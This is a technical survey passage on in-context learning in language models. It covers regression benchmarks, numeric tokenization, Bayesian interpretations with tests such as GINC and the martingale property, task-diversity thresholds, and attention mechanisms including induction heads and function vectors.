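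Beating tree methods on linear data is less impressive than beating linear regression, because tree methods approximate a slope with flat steps, and 50 points allow only a few steps. Linear regression had an average rank of 1.2 across six linear datasets, compared with 7.7 for Claude 3 Opus and 12.8 for GPT-4.

These problems are also much easier than the toy ones. The language models had 50 examples from which to estimate three unknown weights, whereas the toy transformers of Garg and colleagues handled 20 unknown weights with as few as 20 examples. Claude 3 Opus did worse as more features became relevant. With ten features, three of them relevant, it fell behind both random forests and gradient boosting.

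### Curved functions and random networks

Among the nonlinear tests was Friedman #2, a standard benchmark function:

$$y=\sqrt{x_1^2+\left(x_2x_3-\frac{1}{x_2x_4}\right)^2}.$$

Claude 3 Opus beat every conventional method except linear regression with squares and products of the features added. In a later run its mean absolute error was 6.4, compared with 32.8 for GPT-4, on outputs that are typically in the hundreds. The formula's output is close to $x_2x_3$ most of the time, because over the ranges used the fraction never exceeds 0.008 and $x_1$ never exceeds 100, while $x_2x_3$ can reach about 1,760. This explains why adding products to linear regression works so well.

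Because Friedman's functions are public, Vacareanu and colleagues wrote five of their own. One is a rising line with ripples,

$$y=x+10\sin\frac{5\pi x}{100}+10\cos\frac{6\pi x}{100},\qquad 0\le x\le 100,$$

and on this function eight of the ten best methods were language models. But with 50 examples spread over this range, the query usually has a neighbour within a unit or two, and nearest-neighbour methods also did well. A model can thus get a good score by reading off the local trend, without working out the formula.

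Across the five new functions, Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank, 7.2, compared with 9.6 for gradient boosting. The reported average and standard deviation are possible only if it ranked first or second on four functions and thirtieth on the fifth, so its average mostly reflects one poor result.

The language models did worst on functions defined by randomly initialised neural networks. On two such datasets, Claude 3 Opus had an average rank of 17 and GPT-4 had 22.5, compared with 10 for plain linear regression. Garg and colleagues had trained toy transformers to learn two-layer networks in context, so the architecture can do this kind of task. The pretrained models apparently did not learn to do it, perhaps because ordinary text contains many tables with simple trends but nothing like random networks.

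### Regret

To see how quickly the models improve with more examples, Vacareanu and colleagues borrowed the notion of regret from online learning, the study of algorithms that predict one item at a time and then see the answer. Regret is the total loss so far minus the total loss of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)-\min_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(f(x_t),y_t\big).$$

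The data have no noise, so the true function has almost no loss and regret is the model's accumulated error. If the model never improves, regret grows in proportion to the number of examples, $T$. If the error on example $t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, regret grows like $\sqrt T$, and if it shrinks like $1/t$, regret grows like $\log T$. Sub-linear growth means the average error per example tends to zero.

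Vacareanu and colleagues averaged three runs on each of seven datasets and recorded which of the three curves fitted best. A sub-linear curve fitted best on six of the datasets for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, while the straight line fitted best on six for Mistral 7B. GPT-4 also kept improving as the number of examples rose to 500.

Sub-linear regret is weak evidence that a model has found the function. A rule that copies the output of the nearest example achieved it on three of the seven datasets, including both linear ones, because the nearest example gets closer as examples accumulate. Linear regression had linear regret on all five nonlinear datasets because a straight line cannot fit a curve, however much data there is. The analysis shows that the stronger language models use additional examples, but it does not show how they use them.

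### Could the models have seen the data?

Random seeds make it unlikely that a model saw the same 50 examples in training, and a model cannot retrieve a random weight vector from memory. To check further for memorisation, Vacareanu and colleagues told models which Friedman function the data came from, expecting a model that had memorised the benchmark to do better with this information. Errors rose in some cases and fell in others, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They also ran Falcon 40B, whose training data are public. It was weaker than newer models but beat gradient boosting and random forests on the simplest linear dataset, although this result does not establish what the public corpus contains.

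Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) say in *Learning vs Retrieval* that the claim to have avoided contamination is poorly supported. This objection matters less than it seems to for the linear datasets, because a model that has read thousands of regression exercises may still have to infer the current weights from the prompt. Contamination could undermine the claim that the method is new to the model, but that claim was never plausible for a model trained on a web-sized corpus.

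### Tests on later models

The models in these experiments date from early 2024 or before. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, mainly on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how strongly the values at nearby inputs are correlated, and so how smooth the functions are. Gaussian-process regression with the right kernel makes the best possible prediction from the examples, much as least squares does in the linear testbed. Akata and colleagues drew 200 functions for each of four kernels, with one to four input dimensions, and gave the models between 0 and 49 noisy examples.

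The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression and well below the error expected from copying the nearest example. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

This result is hard to interpret because the study does not compare the models with a constant guess. The function values and the noise each have a variance of 0.001, so always answering zero would give a mean squared error of 0.002. Copying the nearest example cannot do better, even when that example is at the same point, because the copied value and the target each carry their own noise. A model could therefore match or beat the nearest-example baseline while ignoring the inputs. Akata and colleagues also found no noticeable difference in error between one and four dimensions. That would be surprising if the models were learning the function, since 49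 points cover a four-dimensional space very thinly, but not if their guesses stayed near the average.

Akata and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on prompts built from smooth functions, in effect training it on the in-context objective. Its errors on new functions fell towards those of Gaussian-process regression, so pretraining alone had not made the model as accurate at this task as it could be.

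### Numbers as text

A toy transformer receives a number as a coordinate of a vector, and doubling the number doubles the coordinate. A language model receives tokens, each of which stands for a learned vector with no built-in relation to size. Some tokenizers use a token for each digit, while Llama 3, according to Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, uses a fixed three-digit scheme. If a tokenizer groups up to three digits starting from the left, the two approaches give:

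| Number | One digit per token | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1234.56 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · . · 5 · 6 | 123 · 4 · . · 56 |
| 123.56 | 1 · 2 · 3 · . · 5 · 6 | 123 · . · 56 |

In the three-digit column, the token "123" stands for 1,230 in the upper row and 123 in the lower one. The model has to use the tokens that follow to distinguish the two. Ni attributes errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to this mismatch between tokens and values. Ni also cites evidence that language models represent magnitude internally, though these representations are noisy and depend on the format.

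This seriously complicates the gradient-descent construction. Its attention head multiplies inputs by each other and adds up errors, which works because the inputs and outputs are already represented as quantities. A language model would first have to assemble each quantity from several positions and combine each example's features and output. Even a toy model with inputs and outputs in separate tokens seemed to use one of its two layers to merge them, which is a much simpler task.

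The output side differs as well. The model writes its answer one token at a time, so its probability for a whole number is a product:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(t_k\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 45% to 199, 30% to 200 and 25% to 201. A toy model trained on squared error would output the mean, 199.8. A language model at temperature 0, the setting that Vacareanu and colleagues used, picks the most probable token at each step. If each three-digit number is a single token, it outputs 199. If each digit is a separate token, it starts with "2", because 200 and 201 together have 55%, and then completes the number as 200. The same probabilities can produce three different outputs, so small numerical differences between a language model and a candidate algorithm don't necessarily mean that the underlying computation differs.

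Formatting can split the probability further. *RELISH* (2026), a paper on numeric prediction with language models, notes that "1.0" and "1.00" are different strings for the same number. A text model may also fail to give a numeric answer. On the one-feature linear dataset, Claude 2.1 gave an invalid output in 71% of runs, usually by declining to estimate a number without context.

In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) trained small transformers to output numbers digit by digit. The usual loss, cross-entropy, doesn't measure how far a predicted number is from the target, yet their models were about as accurate as ones that output a real number directly. Each digit narrows the answer to a smaller interval, and with enough training data the model can learn which intervals lie next to each other. However, Song and Bahri trained their models on numeric targets, whereas a language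 model has to learn the same skill from whatever numbers occur in its corpus.

### Which algorithm?

On the three-feature dataset, neither GPT-4 nor Claude 3 Opus was taking one plain gradient step on the features. For Gaussian inputs, a single gradient step from zero with the best step size leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the squared error, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of examples. With three features and 50 examples, that is $4/54$, or 7%, which corresponds to a mean absolute error of roughly 10. GPT-4's error was 2.26 and Claude 3 Opus's was 0.14. However, every competent algorithm gives nearly the same answer with this many examples, and about half a dozen gradient steps, Newton's method, or solving the equations directly would each have come close to the rounding limit.

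A test with about as many examples as features would better distinguish the algorithms, because their predictions still differ at that point. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* describes a comparison between TinyLlama and two algorithms, one step of gradient descent and GD++, but reports no results from it. Its only results for pretrained models are for GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model on a different problem, classifying points from two clusters.

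TinyLlama would be a poor model to test in any case. Mistral 7B is more than six times as large, yet its overall average rank in the experiments of Vacareanu and colleagues was 37, close to the 41 for always answering the mean of the outputs. Nafar and colleagues dropped Mistral 7B from their study because it was too weak at regression. If TinyLlama failed to match gradient descent, the most likely reason would be that it could not do the task.

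Claude 3 Opus's explanations do not show how it made its good predictions either, because the procedures it described did not produce them. It gave these explanations when it was not told to answer with only a number, and they often did not match its predictions. On the rippled line, it described fitting a straight line and arrived at 40.69, when the correct value was 30.86. When told to give only the number, it answered 30.91. On Friedman #2, it wrote out a linear formula that comes to several thousand, but gave the result as 436.60, close to the true 434.54.

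Nearest-neighbour copying is a more plausible explanation, because attention heads are good at finding similar earlier items. Vacareanu and colleagues compared the language models with 70 versions of this method, varying the number of neighbours, their weighting and the measure of distance. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every dataset in that comparison. On the random networks, however, at least one version of nearest neighbours did better than Claude 3 Opus.

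Boolean functions allow the same comparison without requiring the model to write a multi-digit number, because each input is a short string of zeros and ones and the output is a single zero or one. If the rule is "1 if the first and third bits are both 1", the prompt might give the examples 1110 → 1 and 1001 → 0. For the query 1011 the right answer is 1, but the nearest example is 1001, so copying its output gives 0. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested pretrained models on such functions without updating their weights. According to Vacareanu and colleagues' summary of that work, Llama 2 and GPT-4 performed about as well as nearest-neighbour baselines.

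GPT-4 therefore seems to behave like a nearest-neighbour method on Boolean functions but to do clearly better than one on linear regression, even though digits make the regression task harder to process. This is evidence against the idea that a pretrained model applies one general learning algorithm to any examples. It fits better with the idea that the model does well on the kinds of relation its training text contained and otherwise relies on similarity to the examples in the prompt, though this is still a guess.

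### Stored knowledge in regression

Real regression problems usually have named variables, and a language model may have learned something about them in pretraining. Nafar and colleagues measured how much this knowledge contributes to predictions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three real datasets: used-car prices, insurance costs and chances of admission to graduate school. They gave the models 10, 30 or 100 examples with up to three features, in three versions. The first kept the real names, such as "Mileage". The second replaced them with "Feature" and "Output", as Vacareanu and colleagues had done. The third kept the names but replaced the outputs in the examples with random numbers. A fourth prompt had no examples, only the names and the typical range of the output.

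With anonymous features, the models did better than with no examples and better than always predicting the mean, so they were learning from the numbers. Real names consistently improved the results. Misleading names, such as "Married" in place of "Smoker Status" (both take two values), left errors the same as with anonymous features. Random outputs gave the worst results, and more examples made them worse, so the models were relying on the outputs even when these contradicted their prior knowledge.

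Nafar and colleagues conclude that in-context learning lies on a spectrum between learning and retrieving knowledge, and that the prompt shifts a model along it. The evidence for a mixture is good, but "retrieval" may be too specific a word for how models use prior knowledge. Knowing that price falls with mileage would give a model a useful prior even if it had never seen a table of car prices. The toy regression models have no comparable knowledge, because every feature in their training data is unnamed and every weight is equally likely to be positive or negative.

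### Whether the toy models learn linear regression

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, dispute the assumption, made in the comparison so far, that the toy models do linear regression. They trained more than 30 transformers, with up to 18 layers, on one-dimensional functions $f(x)=ax+b$, drawing $a$, $b$ and $x$ from a standard normal distribution. They distinguish two senses of "learning a linear function". In the weaker sense, a model makes almost no error on new functions from the training distribution. In the stronger sense, it determines $a$ and $b$ from the examples, which would work for any line.

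The models passed the weaker test. Naim and colleagues then drew $a$ and $b$ from wider distributions while keeping the inputs as they were. Least squares makes no error on this data at any width. Mean squared errors for the others were:

| Standard deviation of $a$ and $b$ at test | 12-layer transformer | Average of three nearest neighbours | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
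| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

At three times the training width, the transformer is no better than averaging three neighbours, and at ten times it is far worse. Naim and colleagues found that the predictions level off at what they call boundary values, often close to the largest and smallest values in training. Training on a wider range moved the boundaries outwards but made predictions for small values less precise. They conclude that the models do not use linear regression.

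The failure does not quite establish that conclusion, because a model could compute the right line and still be unable to output a large number. GPT-2-style transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size just before the readout, which limits how large the output can be. The one-layer model of von Oswald and colleagues used linear attention, and it kept matching gradient descent when they scaled the inputs beyond the training range. So the boundaries may come from how the standard architecture handles size, and the model may still be doing regression inside the range. To separate the two explanations, one could look for $a$ and $b$ in the activations of a model whose output has hit the boundary.

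The claim that transformers learn linear regression in context holds for the standard toy models only within the range they trained on. Language models may do better because they write numbers as text, so they don't need larger activations to produce 13,000 than to produce 13. The models in these experiments handled both car prices and insurance costs in the thousands and outputs below one. Testing one model on the same regression problem at several scales would show whether this advantage is real or whether accuracy drops for numbers of a size that is rare in text.

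## Whether in-context learning in language models is Bayesian inference

Claude 3 Opus did well on linear functions and poorly on random neural networks, as one would expect of a learner that starts out treating some functions as more likely than others. The Bayesian account makes this idea precise. Pretraining gives the model a prior, which is a probability for each task it might face, and the examples in a prompt raise the probability of the tasks that fit them. If $\theta$ is the unknown task, the prediction is an average over tasks:

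$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta .$$

By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to the prior $p(\theta)$ times $p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)$, the probability of the prompt if $\theta$ is the task.

Suppose a model knows two tasks, naming a country's capital (prior 0.4) and naming its largest city (prior 0.6). Under either task, the right city has a probability of 0.9 and the other task's city, if different, has 0.05. The query is Turkey, whose capital is Ankara and whose largest city is Istanbul.

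| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the capital task | Probability of "Ankara" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| France → Paris | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Australia → Canberra | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Australia → Canberra, Brazil → Brasília | 0.995 | 0.90 |

If Bayesian inference describes in-context learning, an example pairing France with Paris doesn't change the relative probability of the tasks "name the capital" and "name the largest city", because Paris is both. The Bayesian account doesn't specify how a model computes its predictions, so it is compatible with the view that models learn in context by gradient descent.

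### A corpus made of hidden Markov models

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) applies this account to language models and introduces a small artificial corpus, GINC, to study it. The corpus comes from hidden Markov models, which generate visible tokens from a chain of hidden states, each depending only on the one before. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair. If the entities were people, the properties might be name, nationality and occupation. The entity usually stays the same between steps, while the property changes according to a transition matrix, which Xie and colleagues call the concept. Each of the 1,000 training documents is 10,240 tokens long and uses one of five concepts throughout.

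A prompt also uses a single concept, and consists of up to 64 short sequences separated by backslashes. Each sequence starts from the same property but a random entity, and its last token is the answer. In the biographical version, a training document might be "Einstein, German, physicist", while a prompt would be "Einstein German \ Gandhi Indian \ Curie". A document is very unlikely to go from "German" to "Gandhi", so prompts are out of distribution even when their concept appeared in training.

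The main theorem gives a condition under which this mismatch does no harm. Let $\theta^*$ be the prompt's concept and $k$ the length of an example. For every rival concept $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\Vert\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}}+\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}} .$$

The left side is the average evidence that the tokens of one example provide for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural jumps between examples. If the condition holds, the most probable answer becomes correct as the number of examples grows. The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept is among the training concepts, that the separator does not strongly favour a wrong concept, and that the model reproduces the training distribution exactly.

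The last assumption is the doubtful one, because training loss hardly depends on how a model handles sequences that almost never occur in training, such as few-shot prompts. For example, in Xie and colleagues' experiments with a 50-token vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 84.7% of prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly higher loss, 1.35, but answered 95.8% correctly.

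Models trained on GINC nevertheless behaved like GPT-3 in several ways. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and generally with model size. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and in some settings the models did better with no examples than with one. These parallels make GINC a useful testbed, but a network that only roughly approximates the right posterior could behave the same way.

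The experiments that changed the corpus are more informative. When all documents used one concept, or when transitions were random, extra examples did not help. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts.

Xie and colleagues used GPT-3 itself to test one of the theory's predictions, that longer examples should help even when the number of input–output pairs stays the same, because every token is evidence about the concept. The task, LAMBADA, is to predict the last word of a passage. Five short examples gave 69.8% accuracy, five examples about twice as long gave 70.7%, and ten short ones gave 71.4%. Accuracy rose with longer examples, as predicted, but a gain of 0.9 points is only weak evidence. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%. Under a hidden Markov model the copies would count as new evidence, so this result does not support the theory either.

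### How many tasks it takes to learn a new one

The failure on new concepts might be a general limit of in-context learning or a result of having only five concepts in training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, distinguished these explanations by varying the number of training tasks. They used linear regression with eight input dimensions, up to 16 examples and noisy outputs. They drew a pool of $M$ weight vectors once and reused them across training sequences, instead of drawing a new vector for each sequence.

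Two Bayesian predictors serve as references. One has the pool as its prior, and averages the pool's vectors according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

The other predictor's prior is the whole Gaussian distribution that the pool came from, which gives ridge regression. In one dimension, suppose the pool contains the weights 1 and 3, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, and a prompt from a new task with weight 5 contains the example $(1,5)$. For the query $x=2$, the correct answer is 10. The pool predictor predicts 6, and more examples do not help because 3 is the largest weight it can return. Ridge regression predicts 8 after one such example and 9.4 after four.

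With up to about 64 vectors in the pool, the transformer's error closely matched the pool predictor's, so it did well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With larger pools it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the change by training on more sequences per vector. The extra data brought the transformer closer to the pool predictor when the pool was below a threshold size, and closer to ridge regression when it was above. The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors for a four-layer model and between 16,384 and 32,768 for an eight-layer model. With 32,768 vectors, the standard training run contained about 3,900 sequences per vector, yet the model did not specialise in those vectors.

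Above the threshold, the transformer departs from the Bayesian predictor for its own training tasks but matches the one for a broader prior, so whether it is "non-Bayesian", as the title says, depends on which prior is meant. The transformer also has a higher training loss than the pool predictor, which is the best possible on the training tasks, and it can learn new tasks because it falls short of that optimum. Some models below the threshold approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away again, a case of in-context learning fading.

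Nobody knows whether a language model is above or below such a threshold. In the regression testbed, two tasks differ if their weight vectors differ, but text has no equivalent rule. Translation from French could count as a single task, or legal and literary translation could count separately. If a task is whatever distinguishes one source of text from another, as in GINC, nearly every author might count as a separate task. The first way of counting might give thousands of tasks, and the last many millions. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks.

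Even if researchers agreed on how many tasks a corpus contains, they would have no fixed threshold to compare that number with. The threshold roughly doubled each time the input dimension doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, and it fell when training penalised large weights more heavily. A corpus also repeats some tasks far more often than others, whereas the experiment used all the vectors in its pool equally.

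Mao and colleagues treat the GINC result as skill recognition and the ridge regime as skill learning. The regression experiment shows that one architecture can do either, depending on its training data, and this qualitative finding is more likely to hold in pretrained language models. A language model that handles a randomly drawn slope, which it cannot have memorised, must have something like a prior over all slopes.

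### What next-token training guarantees

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that adaptation to context follows from the training objective for any architecture. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at each position. At position $\ell$, the lowest average loss any model can reach is the entropy $h_\ell$ of that token given everything before it. For a stationary source, whose statistics do not depend on position, extra context cannot increase the remaining uncertainty:

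$$h_{\ell+1}\le h_\ell .$$

A model close to the minimum total loss must therefore be close to the minimum at every position, and its average loss cannot rise as the text goes on. How much the loss falls depends on the data. If every sequence comes from the same biased coin, earlier flips don't help predict later ones, and the loss stays flat. If each sequence comes from one of several coins with different biases, the loss falls because the flips gradually reveal which coin is being used.

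The result holds on average, but predictions for a particular source can get worse at first. Suppose three equally likely coins land heads with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the fair one is in use. Before any flips, the best prediction for heads is 0.5. After one head it is 0.583, because that head is evidence for the 3/4 coin. The loss on the fair coin therefore rises before it falls again. Riechers and colleagues calculated such loss curves for several artificial sources, and the losses of transformers trained on those sources converged to the predicted values. With many coins, the excess loss after $\ell$ flips is about $1/(2\ell)$.

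This explains why token-loss difference should be positive in language models, since text on the web comes from many sources. It explains much less about few-shot accuracy, which depends on different parts of the network. Riechers and colleagues restrict their claim to sequences from the training distribution, and few-shot prompts often lie outside it. In the regression experiment, a model that fully minimised its training loss would behave like the pool predictor and fail on new tasks, so an argument that assumes minimal loss cannot explain how models learn those tasks.

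### The martingale test

Pretrained models are harder to test directly because nobody knows their prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoid this problem by testing a property that Bayesian inference has under every prior if the order of the data carries no information. Such data, like repeated flips of one coin, are called exchangeable.

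Suppose a Bayesian starts with all biases equally likely and sees two heads and a tail. The probability of heads on the next flip is then $3/5$. Now let the Bayesian invent that flip, using those odds, and treat it as data. After an invented head the probability rises to $4/6$, and after an invented tail it falls to $3/6$. The average is

$$\frac35\cdot\frac46+\frac25\cdot\frac36=\frac35 .$$

Data that a model generates from its own predictions contain no new information, so on average they should not change its prediction. This is called the martingale property. If a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 moved to 0.8 after generating a head and 0.5 after generating a tail, its average prediction would rise to 0.68 without any new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that a predictor with the martingale property behaves as if it were uncertain about a hidden variable,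 even if its training never specified one.

Falck and colleagues gave language models a series of observations and had them generate many continuations. They used one statistic to test whether the average generated value drifted along a continuation, and another to test whether a generated value affected the next one differently from later ones. They compared both statistics with the 95% range for a reference Bayesian model. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

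| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in all models shown except GPT-3.5 |
| Invented patient records in words | 80 | 40 | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

In a third check, Falck and colleagues measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as the prompt included more flips. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and came closer to that rate in Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3.

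Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do falsify exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable examples, though language models' known sensitivity to the order of examples was already evidence against it. The case against approximate Bayesian inference is weaker. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of leaving the task at each step adds up. At 1% per step, 22% of continuations go wrong within 25 steps and 63% within 100. Violations in long runs of coin flips are therefore unsurprising even if inference is approximately Bayesian, and the shorter runs on the other two kinds of data are better evidence against that hypothesis.

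The test also depends on the model treating the data as exchangeable. Order matters in many text sequences, so a Bayesian predictor with a prior suited to text would give some weight to alternating or drifting patterns, and could therefore fail the test. The ideal predictor for GINC is Bayesian but does not have the martingale property, because in a hidden Markov model the probability distribution for the next token generally differs from that for a later one. The experiments therefore do not refute Xie and colleagues' version of the account. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also received instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why they did worse than the larger GPT-3 on coin flips.

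### Fitting Bayesian learning curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, instead asked whether accuracy improves with more examples in the way Bayes' rule predicts. They derived a curve for the probability of the correct answer after $n$ examples:

$$\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-} .$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors of the right task and the competing tasks, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of the correct answer under each, and $K$ adjusts how much the model learns from each example. With $K=1$ and the numbers from the capital-city example, the formula gives 0.39, 0.83 and 0.90 after zero, one and two informative examples, matching that example's table.

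They fitted this curve, and three others that have no Bayesian derivation, to small models trained on GINC and to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The errors below are relative to the average value on the curve.

| Curve | GINC, all points | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
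| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |

The Bayesian curve was clearly the best at predicting the rest of a GINC curve from its beginning. Its fitted priors were also roughly uniform, which matches the training data, where the five concepts were equally common. On the language models, the logistic curve fitted significantly better than the Bayesian one, and no other difference was significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian reading is compatible with language models' behaviour but that they have not proved it. That seems right, because any flexible curve that rises and levels off would fit about as well. A stricter test would measure the priors and probabilities separately and then predict the curve without fitting it.

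### Later tests

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that language models often start with a biased expectation about a coin but then broadly update as Bayes' rule requires, so most of the error comes from the prior. This agrees with the martingale test on short runs of coin flips, which the models mostly passed. A biased prior does not explain the failures in that test, however, because 50 observations nearly erase its effect. When Falck and colleagues compared two very different priors in one of their coin settings, the reference range moved by only about 0.0001.

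*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian models can be informative about a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, partly because they show where it deviates. For coin flips, for example, a Bayesian model can help distinguish a bad starting expectation from a bad update to that expectation.

Models also update badly on richer problems. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models from several families and release years in two environments, 20Q and ProteinWorld, where a model has to choose experiments and revise its beliefs. Without reasoning, none updated accurately, and each gave the true hypothesis a probability more than 30 percentage points below an oracle's. The approximation that holds for a coin with one unknown bias therefore does not extend to these environments, at least when the model answers without reasoning.

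## Induction heads and function-vector heads in pretrained models

The coin-flip and learning-curve tests measured only models' predictions. Research on the parts of the network that produce those predictions has focused on two kinds of attention head. Induction heads copy from earlier in the context, and function-vector heads encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Induction heads were first found in two-layer models, and for some years they were the standard explanation of few-shot learning in large models.

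### The induction circuit

Olsson and colleagues build on a circuit from their own earlier work on two-layer transformers that have attention heads but no feed-forward networks. These were small language models, so the first question is whether the circuit matters as much in large ones. It consists of two heads in different layers. Take the sequence "blue fox runs blue", which the circuit continues with "fox":

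| Position | Token | Copied in by the first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | (nothing) |
| 2 | fox | blue |
| 3 | runs | fox |
| 4 | blue | runs |

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position before and copies that token into the residual stream, so position 2 now holds both "fox" and a record that "blue" preceded it. The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 4, it forms a query from the current token, "blue", and compares it with keys built from each position's record of the preceding token. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head copies the token there and raises the probability of "fox".

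If $e(t)$ is the vector for token $t$, an idealised induction head at position $i$ outputs

$$o_i=\sum_{2\le j\le i} a(i,j)\,e(t_j),\qquad a(i,j)\propto\exp\big(\beta\; e(t_i)\cdot e(t_{j-1})\big),$$

where a large $\beta$ concentrates the attention on the best match. The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works on random sequences that never occurred in training.

A one-layer transformer cannot do this, because in the first layer a key depends only on the token at its own position. Olsson and colleagues checked this explanation by letting a model mix each key with the one before it:

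$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change showed a large improvement in token-loss difference, which ordinary one-layer models do not show.

### The claim about large models

Translating a word such as "chien" requires more than copying an earlier word such as "fox". To connect the two, Olsson and colleagues propose a looser version of the copying rule, in which the head finds an earlier item similar to the current one and raises the probability of something similar to what followed it. They hypothesize that heads of this kind account for most in-context learning in large models.

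In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. There they relied on timing, since the heads form in the same short stretch of training in which token-loss difference jumps, and on examples of individual heads. Three of these come from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. The scores measure how the heads behave on repeated random tokens:

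| Head | Attends to the token that should come next | Promotes the token it attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that both finds the right place in the text and copies from it. On random text, the translation head finds the right place but copies only weakly, as one would expect of a head that outputs translations. It therefore fits the first half of the definition much better than the second. Olsson and colleagues say only that these examples make the hypothesis plausible.

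### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) started with the task rather than an attention pattern and asked whether any activation in a few-shot prompt encodes it separately from the words in the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reported a closely related finding in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. A task vector is a hidden state that makes the model perform the task when an experimenter inserts it into a prompt without examples. Todd and colleagues traced their version, the function vector, to particular attention heads.

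For a task $t$, such as giving the opposite of a word, they collected a set $P_t$ of prompts that the model answered correctly. They averaged the output of each head $a$ at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a(p).$$

The words differ from prompt to prompt and largely cancel in the average. What the prompts share, including the task, remains.

Next they broke the prompts by shuffling the outputs. The examples hot → cold, big → small and wet → dry might become hot → dry, big → cold and wet → small. On such a prompt $\tilde p$ the model is less likely to give the correct answer $y$. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

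$$S_{\text{FV}}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,\tilde p}\Big[\,p\big(y\mid \tilde p,\;a:=\bar a^{\,t}\big)-p\big(y\mid\tilde p\big)\Big].$$

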